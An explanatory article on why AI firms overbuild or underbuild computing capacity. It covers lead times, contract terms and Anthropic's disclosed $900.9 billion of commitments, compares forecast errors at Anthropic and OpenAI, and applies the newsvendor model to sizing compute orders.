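# Forecast error in AI compute buildouts: why firms build too much and too little

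## What do AI firms commit to when they order computing capacity, and how far ahead?

AI companies have to order specialized chips, data centers and electricity a year or more before they know how much customers will buy. A firm can end up owing money for machines that earn nothing if it orders too much, or turning customers away if it orders too little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described both risks at a conference in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that Anthropic could lose customers to rivals if it secured too little capacity and could be unable to pay for its orders if it secured too much. Because firms guess differently about uncertain demand, some can have idle machines in the same year that others run short.

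Overbuilding means having more capacity than demand will fill at a price that covers its full cost. Underbuilding means having less capacity than customers would buy at such a price. Both definitions include price because a firm can always fill idle chips by giving the computing away, but that would not make the chips a good purchase.

### Compute and the gigawatt

"Compute" is the industry's term for the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users, which earns the revenue. Much of the hardware can do either job, so a firm with spare capacity in one can often move some of it to the other.

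Firms measure compute in chips, money or electric power. For the largest projects they mostly use power, because new chips do far more work than those of the year before, so the number of chips soon becomes a poor measure of capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei and Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, both estimate that a gigawatt of AI compute costs about $10–15 billion a year.

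Electricity is a small part of that. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $0.6 billion at $70 each. Most of the rest pays for equipment. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50–60 billion to build, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. So a firm that orders one gigawatt too many and cannot use or resell it for a year loses roughly $10–15 billion.

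### From the site to the chips

Lead time is the delay between committing to capacity and being able to use it, and each part of a data center has its own.

A developer starts with a site, but the wait for electricity usually delays a project more than the search for land. In its April 2025 report on energy and AI, the International Energy Agency estimated that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and found that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025.

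Developers who cannot wait for a grid connection install gas-fired generators on site, but there is a wait for generators too. Taking over existing orders is a way to shorten it. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio firm, for $3.4 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. That is about $2 billion per gigawatt, far less than the cost of the chips they will power, so a firm with customers waiting has good reason to pay it.

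The building comes next, and the International Energy Agency put the time to bring a data center into operation at two to three years. Anthropic's leases fit that range. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the leases it had signed but not started by June 30, 2026 begin between 2026 and 2028. Cooling equipment goes in on the same schedule as the building, and engineers may have to size it before the tenant has chosen its chips. This is less of a problem for Anthropic than for most firms, because it runs its models on four families of chips and can fill a finished building with whichever arrive.

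Chips have a shorter lead time. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. It has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, two to five years out. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor, and very few companies make it. One of them, SK hynix, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026, so a buyer without a contract by then would have to wait until 2027 for memory from SK hynix.

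These delays overlap, so nobody has to add them up, and the slowest part sets the opening date.

Commitments become harder to reverse in stages. Early on, a developer can usually give up an option on land or a place in the grid queue at modest cost. A tenant's first large irreversible step is the lease on the building, because the landlord relies on it to borrow money for construction. The second is the chips, which cost much more per year. Anthropic's stated strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). A firm that buys this way can still avoid most of the cost until it signs for the chips. After that, under most of the contracts described below, it can recover only what someone else will pay to take over the capacity. OnePWR found a buyer for its generator orders during a shortage, but in a surplus a firm's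 competitors would be trying to sell too.

Commitments for power and facilities cost less per year than those for chips but last much longer. Anthropic's equipment leases with the chip supplier Broadcom run for five years. Some of its power and facility contracts run for 20 years, with yearly price increases and no cap on the fuel costs that the power supplier can pass on. The cost of a mistaken chip order would mostly end by the early 2030s, but Anthropic could still be paying for a mistaken power contract in the 2040s.

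### Owning, leasing and paying regardless

The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) own data centers on a large scale. An owner pays up front but keeps whatever the equipment is still worth if demand falls short. Anthropic owns very little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and ended that half with about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

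A firm that leases equipment leaves the purchase on another company's books but still has to pay the rent. Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September. Its report, carried by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, describes about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, which neither party can cancel unless the other defaults. Other companies have large obligations of this sort too. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Much of this depends on debt that landlords and suppliers have raised against their tenants' promises to pay.

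A third route is to buy from a cloud company, which owns and runs the machines and sells their use. In the simplest version, the customer pays for what it uses and stops when it likes. But a supplier building a data center for one customer usually asks for a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic has three big contracts with such minimum payments. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the minimums as of November 2: $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through mid-2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

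Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end any of these three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft deal that cover capacity Microsoft never delivered. Weak demand is not grounds for ending them. The suppliers also carry a risk, since they earn the money only as they deliver the capacity.

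Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are much looser. They cover up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end them on 90 days' notice. If one of them does so as soon as it can, Anthropic will have paid a small fraction of the $120.5 billion. If SpaceXAI is the one to leave, Anthropic could lose the capacity just when it needs it.

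Firms pay more for the flexibility of short-term commitments. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under such commitments in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts. Whether the flexibility is worth the extra cost depends on how uncertain demand is.

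Some commitments may never take effect. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of commitments, about 24% of Anthropic's total at the time, that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance, a facility or a permit. Two of the suppliers, Lambda and Nscale, are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nscale has promised only to do its best to raise the money, and Anthropic's deal with Lambda shrinks by $34.9 billion if Lambda fails to get the lease on its building. Some of these conditions are outside Anthropic's control. A deal that depends on the supplier's financing is most likely to fail when lenders turn cautious, which could leave Anthropic short of capacity it had counted on and still wanted.

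### Anthropic's $900.9 billion

Private AI firms rarely publish the terms of their computing orders. Anthropic had to disclose its commitments in the prospectus (Form S-1) it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In the November 10 amendment, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing and related infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, which would pay for roughly five to seven gigawatts for a year at $10–15 billion per gigawatt-year. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

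Anthropic filed a third amendment, the *S-1/A-3*, on November 17 and priced its shares the next day. The amendment did not change the $900.9 billion or the $70.7 billion, and the final prospectus repeats both.

Press reports from the same weeks give much lower totals, and most of them are reasonable counts of different things. The first public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, left the overall total blank, so reporters calculated their own. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) gave one total without chip leases and one with them. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added the estimated cost of the later TPU capacity, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) gave a round figure from a close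 reading of the whole document.

| Figure | Date (2026) | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $518 billion | September 29 | Expected spending with six partners, from the confidential draft | KSL |
| At least $475 billion | October 26 | Future purchases of cloud compute | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | October 26 | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125–150 billion for TPU capacity in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
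| Up to $750 billion | October 26 | Cloud compute plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | October 28 | All compute commitments, rounded | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | November 2 | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | The same total, updated | EconoTimes |

Leases account for most of the difference between $475 billion and $750 billion. New contracts that Anthropic signed while its lawyers drafted the filing account for some of the rest. Between the September draft and the November 2 amendment, the Microsoft minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion and the Google minimum from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion. Forlini says Anthropic signed the $417 billion of contracts on December 31, 2025, but that date looks wrong, because Global Data Center Hub, working from the same filing, puts fixed purchase commitments on that day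 at only $54.6 billion.

Those purchase commitments had reached about $265.6 billion by June 30, 2026, and leases not yet started had grown from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion more. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's rush to order capacity to unexpected demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork. Most of the capacity Anthropic ordered in response to that demand in 2026 will arrive in 2027 or later, when demand may again be higher or lower than the company expected.

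Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is 15% of what it owes in the 12 months from September 30, and a little over 1% of its total commitments.

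This comparison makes the position look worse than it is, at least for now. Customers who are free to leave have mostly been buying more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. The company has also begun offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year deals with fixed minimums. On September 30 it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the coming year's obligations. It then sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

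The commitments for later years will be harder to pay for. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's $70.7 billion, as it appears to, then about $381 billion falls between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate (its "run-rate revenue"). The average yearly bill is about 1.7 times that, before staff and other costs. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, and at that pace run-rate revenue would exceed the average yearly bill within six months, but Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. It can afford the commitments if growth slows gradually, but they are dangerous if growth stops soon.

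### A bad outcome and a bad decision

People who say that a firm got its capacity wrong may mean that the capacity did not match actual demand, or that the firm chose badly given what it knew when it signed. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other.

Suppose a firm believes that demand next year is equally likely to be two gigawatts or six. If it orders two, there is an even chance that it will be four gigawatts short. If it orders six, there is an even chance that four will stand idle, at a cost of $40–60 billion for the year. If it orders four, it is certain to have two gigawatts too few or two too many, so the order will look like a mistake afterwards. Four may still be the best choice, depending on how much a shortage costs compared with idle machines. Counting how often the firm's orders matched demand therefore can't show whether it chose well.

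Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to tell forecast error from deliberate caution. The company told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and has underestimated its needs in the past. The result was underbuilding, and the expensive short-term compute of the third quarter was part of the cost. But Amodei has also said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects demand to exceed about nine times in ten. A firm that ordered only enough for that scenario would be choosing to run short about nine times in ten in order to have a much smaller chance of owing money it could not pay. Amodei may instead have meant that Anthropic buys more than this, but never more than it could afford if growth were that low. Shortages would then be less frequent but still unsurprising.

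So the shortage alone does not show that Anthropic judged badly. A stronger criticism would be that its range of forecasts was too narrow, so that what it took for the 10th percentile was really the 2nd, or that it overestimated the cost of idle capacity and gave up good business to avoid it. Assessing either criticism requires the firm's forecast on the day of the order and the prices and exit terms available then. Outsiders almost never see these, only how much a firm built and how much it sold.

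Likewise, a firm that stakes its survival on the highest forecast may have made a reckless choice even if demand meets that forecast and fills its data centers.

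## How wrong have forecasts of AI demand been?

A few of Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal targets have become public. Anthropic's sales have mostly exceeded its targets, while OpenAI's have fallen short. Outside forecasters have mostly guessed too low, though there are few revenue forecasts to judge them by.

### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, Amodei said the company had trouble with compute because it had tried to plan for "a world of 10x growth per year" and instead saw 80x in the first quarter. The 80x figure is an annualized rate. VentureBeat, covering the talk, claimed in a chart caption that growth had beaten Anthropic's own forecasts "by a factor of eight". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) correctly reported the figure as annualized, but the article's headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, left this out.

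Demand at the end of March was about 1.7 times plan, not eight times. The 80x figure is the growth Anthropic would have had over a full year if it had kept up the first quarter's pace. Growth within the quarter was the fourth root of that, about 2.99x. The planned tenfold annual growth works out at about 1.78x a quarter, and 2.99 divided by 1.78 is about 1.7. An error of about 70% after three months is still very large.

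The run-rate figures fit this calculation. Anthropic's run rate was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. From there, the plan implied about $16 billion by the end of March, and the actual pace implied about $27 billion. VentureBeat reports $19 billion for March and $30 billion for April. Eighty-fold growth in a single quarter would have taken the run rate to $720 billion.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.7x a year, less than half the pace Anthropic had planned for. The table compares its revenue with a steady 10x path starting from $9 billion. Anthropic has not published a quarterly plan, so the path shows only what smooth growth would have produced.

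| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue on a steady 10x path | Actual revenue | Actual divided by path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | $3.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.6 |
| Second | $5.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 2.1 |
| Third | $9.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 1.8 |
| Fourth | $17.1 billion | Not yet reported | – |

Even after the slow third quarter, Anthropic was about three months ahead of the forecast path. If its revenue has grown by around 20% a quarter since the summer, it will end 2026 at ten times its starting run rate, as forecast. A firm that had ordered exactly enough compute for that path would still have been short for most of the year, because so much of the growth came early.

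Anthropic may not have ordered enough compute for 10x growth. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the compute Anthropic had bought "won't capture the full 10x a year". He also guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. His remark about compute and the 10x claim may concern different years, since he was mostly talking about capacity for 2027, whereas Anthropic would have ordered most of its early-2026 capacity in 2024 or 2025. Or Anthropic may have forecast 10x and deliberately bought less, since Amodei said in the same interview that an order sized for 10x would bankrupt the company if growth was 5x.

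Suppose Anthropic had bought enough compute for 5x growth. Demand at the end of March would then have been twice its capacity but only 1.7 times its forecast. The rest of the gap would have come from Anthropic's caution in buying less than it forecast it would need.

### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI aimed to have one billion people using ChatGPT each week by the end of 2025. It had about 900 million in February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Estrada (2026) in *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, and that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned colleagues about paying for future compute contracts. Friar and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the claims "ridiculous". Analysts at the investment firm Wedbush also disagreed that growth was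 weakening.

Reports since the autumn strengthen the sceptics' case. According to the Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), the earlier indication for September was $70 billion, which implies an actual run rate of about $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, so someone may have passed on a forecast as if it were an actual figure.

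OpenAI's revenue growth then seems to have paused. Annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), also citing the Journal. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) describes revenue as flat for two months and gives the weak debut of the GPT-6.2 model as the main cause. To reach $70 billion by the end of December, OpenAI would need to grow 40% in a month.

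These misses of 10–30% are much smaller than Anthropic's, but they were shortfalls, which are more dangerous for a company with large fixed payments. In April, OpenAI was planning to spend up to $600 billion on compute by 2030. A revenue shortfall leaves it with less money than it expected to have to pay for the compute it ordered. The shortfall does not prove that OpenAI has idle machines, because it may have ordered less than its targets called for or moved spare capacity to training.

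### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

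Most of Todd's evidence concerns what AI can do rather than what people will pay for it. He himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. That is a bad miss, but a firm ordering chips needs to know about sales, and Todd scores only three revenue forecasts:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined run-rate revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.
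- *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic was at around $65 billion.
- Todd's own median was $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of 2026, which he thinks may prove too high.

Todd's forecast looks less accurate now than when he published it in October. Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion and OpenAI's November figure of $50 billion add up to $118 billion, a little over half of his median. Anthropic has probably grown since, and Todd may be counting other companies too, but together these would have to make up nearly half of his median. So Todd, one of the more bullish forecasters, may have been far too high, while the superforecasters were at least 30% too low.

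Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on *AI 2027*'s quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Yet *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was far too low, so forecasting the technology well would not have been enough to forecast sales.

Todd's many underestimates are correlated, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would continue. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Such forecasts would nearly all be too low if the faster trend continued, as it did, and nearly all too high if it faded.

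### How lead time magnifies a growth error

Forecasts a few months ahead have been much more accurate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary drawn from press reports, says Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, about 6% more. Anthropic gave investors that projection after seeing its first-quarter results, but by then it was far too late to order chips for the second quarter.

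An error in the growth rate compounds over a longer lead time. Suppose a firm has one unit of capacity, which matches demand today, and orders enough to serve demand that triples every year. That pace is realistic, since Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the amount of compute the industry builds grows roughly threefold a year. If demand only doubles each year, the firm has three units of capacity and demand for two after one year, so 33% of its capacity is idle. After two years it has nine units and demand for four, so 56% is idle. If demand instead quadruples each year, the firm can't serve 25% of it after one year and 44% after two.

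| Time since the forecast | Idle capacity if demand grows 2x a year | Unserved demand if it grows 4x a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 33% | 25% |
| 18 months | 46% | 35% |
| 2 years | 56% | 44% |
| 3 years | 70% | 58% |

If a firm orders enough capacity for demand to grow by a factor of *f* a year, and demand grows by a factor of *g*, the ratio of demand to capacity after *L* years is (*g*/*f*)^*L*. With *g* at 80 and *f* at 10, the ratio is about 1.7 after a quarter and 8 after a year. The "factor of eight" would have been correct if Anthropic had kept growing at its first-quarter pace until December.

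Amodei's own example used larger numbers. If Anthropic began 2026 with annual revenue of $10 billion and assumed 10x annual growth, it would expect $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If revenue grew 5x a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of what Anthropic had planned for.

The table is too pessimistic because it is based on a firm that makes the same mistake every year and never corrects it. A fast year can follow a slow one and cancel part of the error, as happened to Anthropic within 2026. A firm can also change later chip orders after seeing the first year's sales, but it can do much less about the buildings and power contracts it committed to at the start. This is one reason a longer lead time makes a given forecast more expensive to get wrong.

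### Why demand is hard to predict

Sales can jump when a model becomes good enough to do a job that earlier models could not do reliably. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue within six months of its launch and passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. A planner extrapolating from chatbot subscriptions would have had little reason to expect such fast growth.

Firms also can't be sure how soon customers will adopt a new AI ability. Amodei told Patel that he was fairly confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but much less sure when the revenue would follow. He thought it might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five. Large companies adopt even an easy tool months after start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. A firm that predicts the technology correctly can still go bankrupt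 if it expects customers to adopt it two years before they do.

A firm that forecast its revenue perfectly could still buy the wrong number of chips. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high, at $2.4 billion. Each dollar of sales therefore cost about one-sixth as much to serve. A planner who had foreseen the revenue exactly, but assumed that serving costs would grow at the same rate, would have budgeted about six times too much for inference. More efficient models may explain only part of the saving, since Anthropic may also have sold more expensive products or paid less for compute. The cost per dollar of sales could rise again if customers shift to long tasks that need more computing for each dollar they pay.

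Price cuts make demand even harder to forecast because nobody knows in advance how much usage will grow in response, especially for tasks that were too expensive to try before. If a firm halves its price and customers use 50% more, it needs 50% more compute but its revenue falls by a quarter. If they use three times as much, it needs three times the compute and its revenue rises by half. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The figure does not measure how much of the extra usage in those months came from the lower prices.

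Customers can also switch to a rival, which makes one company's demand harder to predict than the whole market's. To explain Anthropic's slow third quarter, Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of several of its Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. A few months later, OpenAI had a disappointing model too.

Finally, a firm may have the customers and the chips but be unable to sell the model as planned. If demand is expected to triple each year but that growth depends on a new model, a three-month delay for safety testing will leave demand about 24% below plan when the chips arrive. Restrictions can similarly reduce demand in part of the market. Mowshowitz also lists data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model among the causes of the weak quarter. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March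 2026, more than a hundred business customers had doubts about staying, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the timing of that dispute when it was ordering compute in 2025.

### What a sold-out firm cannot see

All these figures measure sales. A firm can treat its sales as demand at the price it charges if it has spare capacity. Once it sells out, it knows only that demand was at least as high as its sales, a problem statisticians call censoring.

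Censoring can make growing demand look flat. Suppose a firm can serve 100 units a month and demand over four months is 80, 120, 180 and 270. Its sales are 80, 100, 100 and 100. Anyone forecasting from those sales would conclude that growth had stopped, order too little capacity, and sell out again. If the firm then adds a lot of capacity, sales jump, which looks like a sudden surge in demand even though many of those customers had been waiting for months.

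Something like this probably happened at Anthropic. During its 80x quarter, Claude Code users were complaining about increasingly strict usage limits, so demand may have been more than 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. When Anthropic rented a data center from SpaceXAI in May, it doubled one of the main limits on Claude Code. Some of the 144% growth in the second quarter may therefore have come from demand that Anthropic could not serve in the first.

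A firm can try to correct for this by treating each sold-out month as a minimum when it fits a forecast, but it must still guess how far demand exceeded that minimum. It can also count how often customers hit their limits, but that count can overstate demand. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for more use, and so may want a lot of computing that they would never buy at full cost. Some unserved customers also leave rather than wait. Quiroz-Gutierrez found users saying on social media that they were cancelling Claude over its performance, and a firm that adds capacity a year later may not get such customers back.

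Because of censoring, the public record understates how far firms' forecasts have fallen short of demand. A shortfall like OpenAI's shows up in its revenue, but nobody can measure exactly how much more Anthropic could have sold with enough compute. Anthropic's third quarter is harder to interpret. The company says it has consistently been short of compute, which would mean capacity held back its growth. But it was also giving discounts and, if Mowshowitz is right, losing ground to OpenAI, which would mean demand had weakened. Both could be true if some products had sold out and others had not, but we can't separate the two effects using only the quarterly total.

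## How much should a firm build when it does not know demand?

A firm has to choose a single amount of capacity to order, even when its forecasts range widely. The best amount usually differs from what the firm expects to sell, because an idle machine and a missed sale rarely cost the same. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys newspapers each morning without knowing how many will sell. The seller can't get more during the day, and any left over by evening are worth almost nothing.

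Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, solved this problem for businesses and non-profits such as hospitals. They calculated the acceptable chance of running out from the costs of a shortage and a surplus, whereas some earlier writers had taken that chance as their starting point.

### One more megawatt

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to add one more megawatt of capacity for a year. It pays *c* for the megawatt whether or not anyone uses it. The firm earns *p* if there is enough demand to fill the megawatt, and otherwise gets only the salvage value *s*, which is what the unused capacity can earn through resale or another use. So the firm gains *p* − *c* if it sells the megawatt and loses *c* − *s* if it doesn't.

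Each extra megawatt is less likely to find a customer than the one before, because demand has to be higher to reach it. The firm should keep adding capacity until the expected gain from the next megawatt has fallen to the expected loss. Write *F*(*q*) for the probability that demand is no more than *q*. The best order is then the *q* at which

(1 − *F*(*q*)) × (*p* − *c*) = *F*(*q*) × (*c* − *s*)

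which rearranges to

*F*(*q*) = (*p* − *c*) / (*p* − *s*).

The right-hand side is the critical ratio, the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being one unit over. With a ratio of 0.8, a firm should build enough to meet demand in 80% of possible outcomes and accept a shortage in the other 20%. If a missed sale costs as much as an idle unit, the ratio is 0.5 and the firm should build for median demand.

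### The same forecast, two different orders

To apply the rule to AI, suppose a firm uses all its compute for inference. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. Assume the firm earns that much, pays a typical $12 million per megawatt-year, and, for now, earns nothing from idle capacity.

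Suppose also that demand is lognormal, so it is as likely to be above twice the median as below half of it. Let the median be one gigawatt and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm be 0.8. Demand then has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.45 and 2.2 gigawatts, a one-in-ten chance of being below 0.36, and a one-in-ten chance of being above 2.8.

That wide range is plausible for an order placed two years ahead. In December 2025 Amodei did not know whether Anthropic would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* in the newsletter Sources. If he meant those figures as the 10th and 90th percentiles, the log standard deviation for one year was about 0.36. If an error in the growth rate lasts for two years, the log standard deviation doubles to about 0.7.

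The critical ratio is (50 − 12) / 50, or 0.76, and the best order is about 1.76 gigawatts. The firm should therefore buy about three-quarters more than median demand, even though it will have spare capacity 76% of the time and run short only 24% of the time. An extra megawatt is worth buying if its average revenue exceeds its $12 million cost. The megawatt after the first gigawatt has a 50% chance of finding a customer, so it brings in $25 million on average. At two gigawatts, the chance is 19% and the average revenue is under $10 million. The firm should stop at about 1.76 gigawatts, where the chance is 24% and the average revenue of $12 million equals the cost.

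A firm with the same forecast might earn only $16 million per megawatt. It might be renting out a model that anyone can download, a business in which Patel says it is easy to earn a little more than the compute costs. Its critical ratio is 4/16, or 0.25, so its best order is about 0.58 gigawatts, and it should expect to turn customers away 75% of the time. If demand turns out to be one gigawatt, the higher-earning firm will have 0.76 gigawatts idle and this one will be 0.42 gigawatts short, even though both ordered the best amount for the same forecast.

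The profitable firm's best order also depends on the price of compute staying near $12 million per megawatt. Patel thinks the leading labs may have to pay $25 million or more to get most of the world's supply. If the price rises to $25 million and revenue stays at $50 million, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the best order falls to one gigawatt.

The formula should use the revenue that the last megawatt would earn, but $50 million is an average at its peak. A firm short of compute can serve its best-paying customers first, so the next customer may pay much less than the average. A firm that uses average revenue in the formula will tend to build too much.

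### What idle machines and lost customers are worth

Spare AI chips usually still have some value. Anthropic's finance chief describes moving compute between developing models, speeding up the company's own work and serving customers, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. If spare capacity is worth $6 million per megawatt in other uses, the high-revenue firm's ratio rises to 0.86 and its best order rises from 1.76 to 2.4 gigawatts. The low-revenue firm's best order rises from 0.58 to 0.82 gigawatts.

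Salvage value, however, depends on why the capacity is idle. A firm that has lost customers to a rival may be able to rent its chips to that rival, but it will struggle to do so in an industry-wide surplus. A single figure for *s* is therefore too high in a surplus, when the firm would most need the salvage value.

A shortage can also cost more than the missed sale. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that when demand outruns planned compute, service may become worse and less reliable for customers the firm still serves. Arrow and colleagues allowed for such damage with a penalty for each unit of unmet demand, which adds to the cost of being one unit short. A penalty of $25 million per megawatt would raise the high-revenue firm's ratio to 0.84 and its order to 2.2 gigawatts. Arrow and colleagues also sketched a version in which some disappointed customers leave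 for good, reducing demand in later periods. That version is closer to what AI firms fear, but it needs an estimate of how many customers would never come back.

### Staying solvent

A firm that maximizes expected profit gives equal weight to a billion-dollar loss and a billion-dollar gain. That is reasonable for a newspaper seller who can try again tomorrow, but it is a poor assumption for a firm that one bad year could bankrupt.

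Amodei's approach adds a limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* (2025) has the fullest version of his 10th-percentile remark, made at the New York Times DealBook Summit that December. He wanted to buy an amount of compute such that, even in the 10th-percentile scenario, "we think we can pay for it". His test was whether the company could pay its bills, and a firm can pass that test with far more capacity than it would need in the bad scenario.

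In the worked example, 10th-percentile demand is 0.36 gigawatts. Serving it would bring in $17.9 billion at $50 million per megawatt, enough to pay for about 1.49 gigawatts at $12 million per megawatt. So the firm can order up to 1.49 gigawatts and still cover its compute bill in that outcome, with three-quarters of the machines idle. Ordering 1.49 gigawatts instead of the best order of 1.76 raises the chance of a shortage from 24% to about 31%.

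The table shows what different orders would mean for this firm. Profit here is revenue minus the cost of compute, averaged over all possible levels of demand.

| Capacity | Chance of a shortage | Chance that revenue falls below the compute bill | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.36 GW (10th-percentile demand) | 90% | 0.1% | $13.1 billion |
| 1.00 GW (median demand) | 50% | 4% | $27.6 billion |
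| 1.49 GW (most it can pay for at the 10th percentile) | 31% | 10% | $31.4 billion |
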